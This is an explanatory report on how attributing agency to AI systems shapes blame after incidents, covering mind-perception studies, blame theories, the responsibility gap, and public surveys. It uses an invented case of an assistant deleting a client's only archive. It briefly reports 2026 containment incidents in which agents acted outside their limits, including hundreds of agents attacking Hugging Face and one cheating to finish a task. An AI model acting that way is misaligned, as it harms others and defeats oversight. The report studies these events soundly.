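# How attributing agency to AI shapes expert and public reactions to incidents

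## What it means to attribute agency to an AI system

Attributing agency to an artificial intelligence (AI) system means regarding it as something that plans, decides and controls its own behaviour. People have talked about computers this way for decades, but the habit matters more now that companies sell AI agents. PBS News describes these as systems that work on their own to handle tasks for humans (*AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, 2026). An agent can do damage because it can delete files or send messages without asking first. When that happens, some people think the machine chose badly, while others think the product was faulty or the company was careless.

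In an invented example, a small architecture practice uses an AI assistant for office work. The shared drive is nearly full, so the office manager tells the assistant to free up some disk space. The assistant finds a very large folder that nobody has opened for two years and deletes it. The folder held the only copy of a client's archive.

Two colleagues describe the same incident. One says, "The assistant decided the archive was junk and wiped it." The other says, "We let a piece of software delete files on a drive with no backup." They agree on every fact, except perhaps on whether the assistant "decided" anything, but their listeners will ask different questions. Someone who hears the first account will ask why the assistant did that, whether it understood what the folder was, and whether it will do the same next week. Someone who hears the second will ask who gave the software permission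 to delete files and why nobody had made a copy. The first set of questions leads to an examination of the machine, while the second leads to choices that people made months earlier. An investigator who starts with one set may never get to the other.

The company that built the assistant is its developer, the practice that put it into service is its deployer, and the office manager who gave the instruction is its user.

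### Seeing a mind in a machine

Psychologists use "mind perception" to mean the judgement that something has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. Waytz, Gray and colleagues point out in *Causes and consequences of mind perception* that people see minds in gods and gadgets and sometimes fail to see them in other people.

Such judgements seem to have two main parts. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) used an online survey to identify them. They called one "agency", which means being able to make plans and carry them out, and the other "experience", which means being able to have sensations and emotions. Agency included self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Because consciousness and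 desire both fell under experience, a person can attribute a good deal of agency to a machine without attributing consciousness to it. Gray and colleagues linked agency to responsibility for one's actions, and experience to the right not to suffer harm.

Later researchers have shortened the survey. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) measured perceived agency with two questions, one about how far an entity can make plans and work towards goals and the other about how far it can exercise self-control. Two more questions, about pain and pleasure, measured perceived experience. Each answer was on a scale from 0 to 100. The office manager could reasonably give the assistant 60 for planning and 0 for pain.

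Ladak and colleagues asked separately whether an entity would deserve moral responsibility for a bad outcome. This lets researchers test whether people who see agency in an entity also blame it. The original agency dimension is a poor instrument for that test because it already includes morality.

Psychologists disagree about whether there are exactly two dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, called that conclusion premature, and others have proposed models with one, three or five. Research on AI still usually uses the two dimensions. For example, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, used them to measure how far mock jurors humanised the AI systems they use every day.

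### Perceived agency, actual agency and their neighbours

People can see more or less agency in a machine that has not changed. Waytz and colleagues observe that a car seems mindless while it responds predictably, but seems to have a mind of its own once it starts to lurch and stall. Their explanation is that people attribute intentions to a thing when they cannot otherwise account for what it does. Lack of control has a similar effect. In one experiment they describe, people who were denied control over a set of animated marbles saw more intention in the marbles. Bad outcomes also look more intentional than good ones. An AI assistant that has cleared old folders for months may seem like a mere utility until it deletes the wrong one, when it starts to seem like an agent. The impressions people form after an accident are therefore weak evidence about what the machine is.

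Whether the assistant has agency depends on what one requires of an agent. On one leading philosophical view, an agent must act on mental states such as beliefs and desires. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use a less demanding definition, which covers systems that can carry out increasingly complex, goal-directed action across several domains with limited external control. A robot that finds its way across a room counts as goal-directed even if it has no beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. On this account, agency comes in degrees along four dimensions: autonomy, effect on the environment, complexity of goals, and generality. The assistant plainly has some agency in this sense. A philosopher who holds the stricter view could accept how the assistant was rated on all four dimensions, and agree about what happened to the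 folder, but still deny that the assistant is an agent.

This agency comes partly from the deployer's choices. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings, and they contrast an AI financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes them. If the practice had set up its assistant to propose deletions for a person to approve, the model would have been just as capable, but the archive would probably still exist.

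Autonomy, meaning how far a system chooses its own goals or means without outside direction, is only one part of agency. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, separate the choice of goal from the choice of means, and the office story can be divided the same way. If the manager had typed "delete this folder", the manager would have chosen both. With "free up some disk space", the manager chose the goal and the assistant chose the means. An assistant that began clearing the drive with no instruction would have chosen both. Autonomy and planning ability do not always go together. A chess program plans many moves ahead, but it pursues only the goal its programmers gave it and plays only when somebody starts a game.

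Attributing agency to the assistant doesn't settle whether it is conscious. A machine could rate high on all four of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions of agency without feeling anything. Feeling doesn't require much planning either, since a newborn baby feels a great deal but plans very little.

Legal personhood differs from all of these. A legal person is someone or something that can own property, go to court and be held responsible there for harm. Companies qualify without needing a mind. Waytz and colleagues recall a case in which four justices of the US Supreme Court denied that corporations have consciences, beliefs, feelings, thoughts or desires. The case concerned free speech, and companies continued to sign contracts and pay damages. Many people may see a mind in an AI system, but Nguyen and colleagues explain that under American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, it cannot be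 a defendant, bear fault or compensate a victim. A court has to trace responsibility to a human being or a company.

### Intentional language without belief in feelings

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits such as wishes, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. The word is usually used as a criticism, but some anthropomorphic language is useful, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic account of why.

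*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a player might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. The physical stance involves tracing the electricity through the circuits. The design stance involves learning how the program works and assuming that it will run as designed. The intentional stance involves treating the computer as a rational opponent, working out the best move given the aim of winning and the position on the board, and expecting that move. For the best chess computers of 1971, the intentional stance was already the only practical method, because the programs had become too complex even for their designers to follow.

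Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, breaks the method into steps. We first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. We then work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Finally, we predict that it will act to further its goals in light of those beliefs. Applying this to the office assistant takes a few seconds. The assistant "wants" free space and "believes" that a huge folder nobody has touched in two years is a good place to find some, so it will target the archive. The office manager could have correctly predicted this without knowing anything about how the software works.

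People can predict an AI assistant's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it without assuming that it feels anything. Dennett argued that the prediction is the same whether one speaks of a computer's beliefs and desires or of its "information-store and goal-specifications". He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it borrows only the ideas of rationality, perception and action from the human case, not hopes or pleasures. People can also drop this stance when another suits them better. A chess player treats the computer as an opponent, while a repairer looks for the broken part. Theriault and Young (2014) make a similar point about ordinary speech, noting that someone can think of a car as having "a mind of its own" while understanding that real mental states may need a brain.

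By 1981, Dennett had gone beyond "as if" and held that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. He conceded that he had persuaded few people. Even this stronger view is only about belief, so a reader can accept it without supposing that the assistant feels anything when it loses or finds a file.

The method also cannot predict breakdowns, because it assumes that the system is well designed for its goals. If the assistant had deleted the archive because of a corrupted index, describing what it wanted would not have explained the deletion.

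Everyday language makes it hard to distinguish using goals to predict an AI system's behavior from attributing feelings to it. "It was looking for space, so it took the biggest folder" explains an action by the goal that would have predicted it. "It didn't care about the client" is more ambiguous. The speaker may mean only that nothing in the assistant's goals concerned the client, which is true and worth knowing, but most listeners will hear an accusation.

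### Causing, foreseeing, being to blame and paying

An accusation raises the question of who is responsible. In studies of AI harm, this covers at least four questions: who caused the harm, who could have foreseen it, who is to blame, and who should pay. The answers can be different parties.

Causation is the least selective. Lawyers often begin with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened without a given act. Nearly everyone in the office story counts as a cause under this test. The archive would have survived if the assistant had not deleted it, but also if the manager had not given the instruction, the practice had kept a backup, or the developer had not let the software delete files permanently. The client could have kept a copy too. Nguyen and colleagues trained their mock jurors with a deliberately absurd case in which an identity thief steals a pensioner's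 benefits. The theft would not have happened if the pensioner had died before retirement, but nobody would fault him for staying alive.

The test of foreseeability in that training was what reasonable observers could foresee about an action of that kind, not what the people involved knew. The office manager may not have known what was in the folder, but anyone who lets software clear out a shared drive can expect it to delete something valuable eventually. Carro and Lagnado had people rate how far the AI, as well as the human, could have foreseen the outcome. The question is stranger when asked about an AI, because a high rating already treats the system as something that looks ahead.

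Blame is moral criticism, and it can differ from both. The manager helped to cause the loss, but if the owners never mentioned that the assistant could delete files permanently, they will probably receive most of the criticism. Nguyen and colleagues use "blame" differently, as interchangeable with legal fault, which in their experiment required causation, foreseeability and a lack of reasonable care. Their figures therefore measure something narrower than moral disapproval.

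Liability is a legal duty to answer or pay for harm, and its size need not match anyone's share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% at fault, one defendant 1% and a second defendant 98%. Under an American rule called joint and several liability, the victim may collect $99,000, the whole loss minus the victim's own share, from the first defendant alone. A person can sensibly name the assistant as a cause of the client's loss, and can perhaps blame it, but the client would recover nothing by naming it as the one who should pay.

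How researchers collect these judgements affects what they can find. Carro and Lagnado used a separate scale from 0 to 100 for each party and each question, so a participant could blame both the AI and the user heavily. When mock jurors divide fault in percentages, assigning more to one party leaves less for the others.

### Containment incidents

A containment incident occurs when an AI system acts outside the environment or limits that people have set for it. Developers try to test agents in closed-off computer environments, but *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reported in September that AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside. Several such incidents came to light in 2026, most notably in July, when some 700 agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging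 Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026). These events divided both the public and experts. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent a repetition as agents grow more capable. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), rejected the word "rogue" that headlines had used, because the agent had done what people asked it to do, by cheating. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) described conventional failures of safeguards for which a company can be held responsible. It warned official investigators that starting with the model's behaviour rather than managers' decisions risked building the company's defence for it.

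## Theories of how people assign blame

Psychologists have several theories of how people come to blame someone for a bad event. Most come from studies of how people judge other people, so applying them to an AI system takes some inference. Theorists disagree about whether observers examine the evidence before blaming anyone, and about which features of a culprit's mind matter.

### The Path Model of Blame

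Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, start from the observation that blame needs grounds. People can call an act wrong without explaining why, but they can't insist that a man deserves blame and then fail to give a reason. Malle and colleagues think that having to justify blame in public shapes how people arrive at it in private. According to their Path Model, an observer works through these questions:

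1. Has something happened that violates a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it? If not, the observer may feel angry or sad but has nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? Self-defence can remove most of the blame, while selfishness or revenge adds to it.
5. If not, did the agent have a duty to prevent it, and the capacity to do so? Capacity means being able to foresee the event as well as being able to stop it.

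Malle's laboratory tested the order by giving people bare descriptions of bad events and letting them ask whatever they wanted. They mostly asked about causes first, then about intention, and then, for intentional acts, about reasons. In a second version, the experimenters offered pieces of information, and the same order appeared even when people had only two seconds to accept or refuse. The results were less clear for unintentional events. People often asked whether someone could have prevented the event, but they also asked for background and who else had been involved. Most AI accidents are not intended by the humans involved, so the model has weaker support for the events most relevant to this report.

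When people assign blame, they don't ask about details already included in the description of an incident. For example, "The assistant decided the archive was junk and wiped it" includes an agent, an intention and a poor reason, so a listener who accepts this description has little left to ask before blaming the assistant.

Causing harm isn't enough for an agent to be blamed. Malle and colleagues add that the agent must be able to understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people don't blame babies. Kneer and Stuart make the same point in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), arguing that it makes little sense to say that a toaster that starts a fire should have known better.

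In the office story, losing a client's only archive plainly violates a norm. The remaining answers might look like this:

| Question | The assistant | The office manager | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it, or they, cause the loss? | Yes, by deleting the folder | Yes, by asking for more space | Yes, by letting the software delete files permanently |
| Was the loss intentional? | The deletion was, but the assistant had no information that this was the only copy | No | No |
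| Was there a duty to prevent it? | Only if norms apply to software at all | Some, as the person giving instructions about a shared drive | Yes, as the maker of a tool that deletes customers' files |
| Was there a capacity to prevent it? | Perhaps, by listing the contents and asking first | Perhaps, by asking for a list of folders first | Yes, by adding a recycle bin or a confirmation step |

The two colleagues could agree on both human columns and still disagree about the assistant. One thinks that software cannot understand a norm, so only people can be blamed. The other thinks the assistant understands norms well enough, so must decide whether to treat the loss as intentional. Malle and colleagues hold that people's ordinary concept of an intentional act includes awareness of what one is doing. At most, the assistant was aware that it was deleting a folder, not that it was destroying the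 only copy of a client's records. The second colleague should therefore treat the loss as unintentional and ask whether the assistant could have checked.

Knowing about a risk can create a duty to take special care, so a developer that had already received complaints about wrongly deleted folders would deserve more blame than one that had not.

### Culpable control

Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, discusses many of the same factors but doubts that people weigh them in such an orderly way. In this account, observers judge three kinds of control. Volitional behaviour control links mind to act, and depends on whether the person chose to act or was compelled. Causal control links the act to its consequence, and shrinks when other causes contribute. Volitional outcome control links mind to consequence, and depends on whether the person wanted and foresaw what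 happened. The office manager freely typed the instruction, had only partial causal control because the assistant picked the folder, and neither wanted nor foresaw the loss.

All three come in degrees. They can also be distorted, because people react emotionally to an event and to those involved before they finish assessing it. Alicke calls these reactions spontaneous evaluations. An unfavourable one leads to "blame validation", in which the observer exaggerates the culprit's control, accepts weaker evidence, or looks for evidence that supports the blame.

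In one of Alicke's experiments, participants read about a speeding driver who had an accident on a route with a slippery road and an obscured stop sign. Some read that he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, others that he was hiding cocaine. Participants attributed the accident more to the driver and less to the road when he was hiding cocaine. In another experiment, participants read about a subway passenger who felt threatened by a group of teenagers and shot one of them, and could then choose which witnesses' testimony to read. When the teenagers turned out to be star athletes collecting money for their team, 75% of participants chose to read more testimony for the prosecution than for the defence, compared with 40% when the teenagers turned out to be gang members.

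Malle and colleagues reply that the cocaine result may not be a bias. A man hiding drugs might drive faster and less carefully than a man hiding a present, and nobody measured whether participants assumed this. They also report experiments in which people lowered their blame after hearing mitigating facts as readily as they raised it after hearing aggravating ones. People who wanted to blame should have resisted the mitigating facts, so this is good evidence against a general desire to blame. The subway result is harder to explain this way, because it concerns which evidence people wanted to see. Spellman's *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* takes a position between the two, suggesting that blame and causal judgement may influence each other repeatedly as people imagine how things could have gone differently.

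If Alicke is even partly right, attitudes towards AI companies affect blame as much as anything about the AI itself. Someone who already distrusts the company will read ambiguous records as proof that the company should have foreseen the loss, while someone who fears AI may read the same records as proof that the assistant knew what it was doing.

Alicke also argues that people prefer human causes to environmental ones, partly because they can more easily imagine correcting a reckless driver than altering a rainstorm. An AI system fits neither category well. An observer who sees the assistant as part of the office's surroundings will probably be quick to blame the people involved. But observers can also easily imagine the assistant asking before it deleted anything, which makes the assistant tempting to blame as well.

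### Harm and the search for a mind

A third group of psychologists gives the victim a central role. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, argue that people understand wrongdoing through a template of two minds, an agent who intends harm and a "patient" who suffers it. When only one is apparent, people tend to infer the other. Gray and colleagues call this dyadic completion and compare it to an optical illusion in which people see a triangle that nobody has drawn. If so, someone who sees suffering is likely to look for a mind responsible for it. In the Path Model, by contrast, an observer who finds no agent may simply be left sad or angry.

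The template also implies that people have trouble seeing the same individual in both roles. In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) report seven studies of this inverse relation. In the first, 69 people imagined Sam pushing a tray of glasses off a table, so that a shard cut Roger's leg. Pictures showed each of them as either 5 or 25 years old. Participants held the young Sam less responsible than the adult Sam and thought the young Roger felt more pain than the adult Roger. This study alone is weak evidence for typecasting, because people may hold these two beliefs about children independently. Later studies varied the two qualities more directly, and Gray and Wegner report the same pattern across a range of targets and situations.

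Gray and Wegner recount that people in the 2007 survey of mind perception saw a robot, much like God, as an agent with little capacity to feel. Gray and colleagues similarly describe corporations as high in agency and low in capacity to suffer. Under this theory, an AI system and the company that built it therefore both look more like culprits than victims.

Other researchers have challenged the theory. *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (2012) argues that a definition of morality with exactly two roles is far too narrow. *The Agency of Harmful Agents* reports experiments in which people denied agency and other human qualities to those who did harm, whereas typecasting implies that people should attribute agency to them. If that result carries over to machines, people might see an assistant that destroys an archive less as a schemer and more as something broken.

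These theories don't explain when people see a mind in a machine. In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo name three influences on anthropomorphism. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, as it does when software writes "I" and apologises. The second is the wish to understand and explain what something does, which they call effectance motivation. The third is the desire for company. Someone who treats the office assistant as a tool in the morning might treat it as a colleague after a long evening alone with it.

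Effectance motivation, the wish to predict how things will behave, would explain why a machine starts to seem like an agent once it misbehaves. Attributing goals and beliefs to the machine is the easiest way to predict what it will do next. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) links the wish to predict with enemies and the wish for affiliation with friends. A frightened observer might therefore think a lot about what an AI system is planning without assuming it feels anything.

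Surveys taken after an incident are difficult to interpret. If people who see a mind in the AI system also blame it more, they may blame it because they see a mind in it. But the harm may also have led them to do both, by surprising them or prompting them to look for an agent. To separate these explanations, researchers have to randomly vary the system's apparent abilities while keeping the harm the same.

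### What the theories predict about AI

In the Path Model, observers judge each party separately, so blame is not a fixed sum. Blaming an AI assistant should therefore usually raise total blame, and blame on people should fall only if observers also think those people had less of a duty or less power to prevent the harm. Seeing the assistant as more capable could shift blame on its developer in either direction. A more capable assistant's behavior is harder to predict, which lowers the developer's capacity to prevent the harm, but releasing such an assistant may also seem to carry a heavier duty.

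Under Alicke's theory, blame is more likely to shift from people to the AI, because each additional cause reduces a person's causal control. However, blame validation would keep the blame on a person or company the observer dislikes.

Dyadic morality also gives some reason, though a weaker one, to expect a transfer of blame. Once observers see the assistant as the agent, they have less need to look for another. Gray and colleagues never claim that there can be only one agent, but they cite a study in which people judged a drug company less harshly for raising a price through an intermediary than for raising it directly. An AI system that people see as an agent could be the same kind of intermediary for a company.

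Only experiments with separate ratings for each party can settle the matter.

**Does perceived experience matter as well as perceived agency?** Suppose two assistants plan equally well, but people believe that one of them can also feel distress. Typecasting predicts that people will blame that one less. The Path Model predicts no difference, because none of its questions concerns the culprit's own pain. But understanding pain may matter even if feeling it doesn't. Kneer and Stuart suggest that an agent with no grasp of what pain is cannot fully understand harm, or therefore a risk of harm. An experiment that presents a machine as having feelings may unintentionally imply that it has this understanding too.

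Theories of blame differ on whether autonomy matters apart from perceived mind. Suppose an assistant knows what an archive contains and deletes it because a manager ordered it to, while a crude program that knows nothing about the files is free to clear whichever folder is largest. The assistant should receive more blame if perceived mind drives blame, and the program should receive more if autonomy does. Alicke's theory gives autonomy its own role, since a shop clerk held at gunpoint has a normal mind but very little control. In the Path Model, autonomy matters indirectly, as evidence about who intended the outcome and who could have stopped it. Typecasting has no separate place for it. Experimenters rarely separate autonomy from perceived mind, because describing a machine as making its own choices also tends to make it sound clever.

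### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

These theories describe whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a problem about deserved blame in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible only for what they could know about and control. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. It would then be unfair to hold either responsible, and the machine cannot take responsibility itself. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some harms.

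The main reply is that people can be blamed for choosing to use something they knew they could not predict. Anyone in the office could have known that the assistant would eventually pick a wrong folder, even if nobody could have known which one, and a backup would have worked for any of them. People already assign blame this way. Malle and colleagues note that people blame the owner of a dog that bites a child in the park, since the owner should have used a leash. Alicke observes that a man who locks himself out while an appliance is running can't excuse the resulting fire by saying he was locked out. The reply is weaker when nobody had imagined that kind of harm and no general precaution would have prevented it.

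Perceiving an AI as an agent could further reduce the blame people place on its developer. Malle and colleagues add that parents have a duty to prevent a young child's transgressions, but not those of a grown-up child at work. People will probably blame a developer whose product seems like a dog off its leash. If they come to see the product as more like an adult who has left home, they may not blame the developer, even if the developer is just as able to prevent the harm. Kneer and Stuart distinguish this danger from Matthias's problem and call it a kind of "retribution gap", which companies could exploit because people are willing to blame the machine. This gap can arise even when somebody plainly deserves the blame.

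Madeleine Clare Elish described a different error in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which happened after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to take over a plane they rarely flew by hand. In the office, the person most likely to absorb the blame is the manager, who typed one sentence and whose name is on the request.

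The nearest person sometimes deserves the blame, because they may have had the last chance to prevent the harm. Under the Path Model, that depends on what the manager could have foreseen and stopped. If the assistant had warned that deletions were permanent and the manager had clicked through without reading, much of the criticism would be fair. If it gave no warning, and the manager had never learned that it could delete anything permanently, the people to question are those who built it that way and those who connected it to a drive with no backup.

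## How much mind people see in AI systems, and how threatened they feel

In most theories of blame, the mind that observers see in a culprit plays some role, so how these theories apply to AI depends partly on how much mind people see in it. Surveys suggest that people see a modest ability to plan and almost no ability to feel. Americans have become more worried about AI since 2021 but no more likely to think that any of it is sentient (able to feel).

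### The 2007 survey and its robot

The study that identified agency and experience as two dimensions of mind asked people to compare characters rather than score them individually. Gray and colleagues showed website visitors two of 13 characters at a time, such as a five-year-old girl and a chimpanzee, and asked which was more capable of, for example, feeling pain. The other characters included a frog, a fetus, a dead woman and God. Each survey covered all 78 possible pairs for one of 18 mental capacities or one of six personal judgements, such as which character would deserve more punishment for causing a death. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

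The only machine was Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responded to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling. According to Ladak and colleagues, Kismet ranked between the chimpanzee and the girl in agency, and about level with the dead woman in experience. Because these rankings are relative, they show that people saw more agency in Kismet than in the chimpanzee, but not whether they thought it had much. Kismet also couldn't hold a conversation or delete a client's archive, so its result is now mostly of historical interest.

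The survey's moral findings have had more influence. Across the 13 characters, judgments that a character deserved punishment correlated at 0.82 with perceived agency and only 0.22 with perceived experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. People would rather punish an adult than a baby or a frog, and they also see more agency in the adult. But these correlations compare different kinds of beings, so they don't establish that someone who sees unusual agency in a particular robot will want to punish it more.

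The dimensions of experience and agency also overlap. Gray and colleagues classed consciousness under experience, but it loaded almost equally on both dimensions (0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency). Answers to a poll question about whether a chatbot is conscious may therefore reflect both the experience and the agency people see in it.

### Chatbots, robots and self-driving cars

Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans about a more modern set of machines. Their list had 26 entities, of which 14 were AI systems and the rest ranged from a rock to an adult human. Each participant rated a random 13 from 0 to 100, each shown with a picture and a two-sentence description.

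The AI systems' average scores for agency ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robotic puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. A rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. Every AI system scored higher than a hard drive and lower than an ant. Their scores for experience were lower and closer together, from 5 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 17 for Jennie, which still scored far below an ant.

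The study's moral agency score averages participants' ratings of how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. The machines' scores varied much more on this measure, and their order was different.

| System | Perceived agency | Perceived experience | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Middle of the AI systems | About the same as a rock | About the same as a cat |
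| Roomba | Among the lowest | Lowest of the AI systems (5) | Lowest of the AI systems (23), similar to a crab |
| Cicero | Highest of the AI systems (39), close to a toddler | Very low | Third lowest of the AI systems |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving car | Among the highest, similar to a chicken | Very low | Highest of the AI systems (55), similar to a chimpanzee |

Cicero and the Tesla are the most informative pair. Participants thought Cicero planned at least as well as the car and felt about as little, yet they held the car far more responsible. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the stakes explain the difference, since a car, unlike a board-game program, can kill someone. The next three systems were Sophia, a humanoid robot, and the chatbots Replika and Wysa, which offer companionship and mental health support. A bad reply from either chatbot could seriously harm a vulnerable user.

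Perceived mind weakly predicted moral agency. Ten more points of perceived agency were associated with about three more points of moral agency, and the association for perceived experience was almost the same. Together they explained 11% of the variation. The result for experience fits poorly with moral typecasting, which implies that people should hold a machine less responsible if they think it can suffer. A correlation can't refute the theory, though, because participants who are impressed by a machine may rate it higher on every question.

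Ladak and colleagues did not ask about the companies that made the machines, so some participants who called the Tesla responsible may have meant its maker. After a further analysis, the researchers thought this was unlikely to explain their findings, but the study can't show whether people hold Tesla less responsible when they hold the car responsible.

### Autonomy and sentience provoke different reactions

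*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of perceived mind by varying how an imaginary office assistant called Corion was described to 2,702 Americans in four experiments. Three earlier pilot studies with 374 other people examined what "autonomy" and "sentience" mean to the public. People associated autonomy with independence and making one's own choices. They associated sentience with pain, pleasure and moods, but also with free will and human-like intelligence, so the everyday idea of sentience already includes some autonomy.

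In the first experiment, 254 people read about a Corion with or without autonomy. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze came through the room and dropped its assigned maths to read about wind. The other Corion stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. In the second experiment, 256 people read about a Corion that felt intense pleasure in the breeze or one that felt nothing. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

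Participants rated Corion's mind and then answered questions about AI in general. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Effect of autonomy (first experiment) | Effect of sentience (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Corion has the other quality too | 1.30 | 1.64 |
| AI deserves decent treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
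| Considerations of fairness apply to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| AI may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Governments should ban some advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

Both descriptions made AI seem more threatening, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. However, readers who learned that Corion had feelings also concluded that it controlled its own life, and that conclusion may have caused their fear.

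The third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, separated the effects of sentience and autonomy by telling every participant whether Corion had each quality. For example, one version could enjoy the breeze but couldn't turn itself on, while another could turn itself on but felt nothing. In these experiments, sentience had no detectable effect on how threatened people felt. Autonomy still increased threat in both, but accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the third and 0.3% in the fourth. Sentience still influenced whether people saw a mind in Corion much more than autonomy did, and both qualities increased moral concern for AI.

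Pauketat and colleagues also suggest that the change may have happened because ChatGPT had appeared by the third experiment and altered what people had heard about AI. Either way, seeing more mind in an AI system doesn't reliably make people more afraid. People may sympathize with a chatbot that seems to suffer without feeling threatened by it, and an agent that sets its own goals can alarm them even if they are sure it feels nothing.

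People who felt more threatened tended to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58, but describing an AI assistant as autonomous never changed that support. Describing it as sentient raised support in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. A short story about one assistant was apparently not enough to change people's views on regulation.

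The effects on threat were small, but they may be larger after a real incident. Corion never hurt anyone, and the story presented it as the victim. The threat questions were also about robots and AI as a whole, so Corion could only affect the answers by changing people's opinion of robots and AI in general.

### How many people think current AI can feel

The longest series of public surveys comes from the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers also worked on the two studies above. It asked new samples of Americans the same 86 questions in five waves between 2021 and 2026. *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that 17% of the 1,344 adults surveyed in November 2026 thought some current AI systems were sentient, compared with 18% in 2021. The share who attributed emotions to AI rose between 2021 and 2023 but had fallen back by 2026.

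This stability is surprising given how many people now talk to chatbots. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) in the previous week, up from 52% in early 2025.

Fear, however, has grown. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* that more than 82% of the Sentience Institute's respondents expected sentient machines to harm people, up from 69% in 2021. The question may have been broader, because Pauketat and colleagues give the same 69% as the share who thought AI might harm people in the United States. Belief that AI is sentient did not rise, so it can't explain the growing fear. People may now see more autonomy in AI, which would fit the experiments with Corion. But Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the survey's researchers, also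 pointed Gault to job losses, data centres and "slop", all of which people can resent without seeing a mind in AI.

Expertise affects how much mind people see in AI systems less than one might expect. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the American public in May 2024. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that any AI system already had subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive or feel from its own point of view. The median member of the public gave 5%. Both groups thought that AI systems with subjective experience were more likely than not to exist by 2100.

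The public and researchers differed more over whether certain abilities require subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI system would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that a majority of researchers thought required it. As AI systems take on more of this work, the public may come to believe they have feelings, even if researchers see only competence. That could also affect how afraid people are, because 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous than those without it, compared with 46% of researchers.

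It is unclear whether using AI leads people to see more mind in it. Futurism's *For most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality* describes a survey of 300 Americans in which frequent users of ChatGPT were more inclined to see it as having a mind. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that users of Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, gave it an average of 5.74 for perceived mind, while ChatGPT users gave theirs 3.81. The two groups hardly differed on moral agency. Neither result shows that use changes people's opinions, because those who are ready to see a mind in a chatbot may also be the ones who choose a companion app or keep coming back.

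Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) found the opposite pattern when they compared two survey samples in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. They put the same questions to 1,099 people from a nationally representative panel and 1,510 from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The Prolific participants were more than twice as likely to have had a conversation with an AI system (64% against 29%), but they saw less mind in AI, felt less threatened by it, and were less likely to think that sentient AI already existed (11% against 17%). Within the samples, however, people who read and watched more about AI tended to see more mind in it. Familiarity may well affect different people differently.

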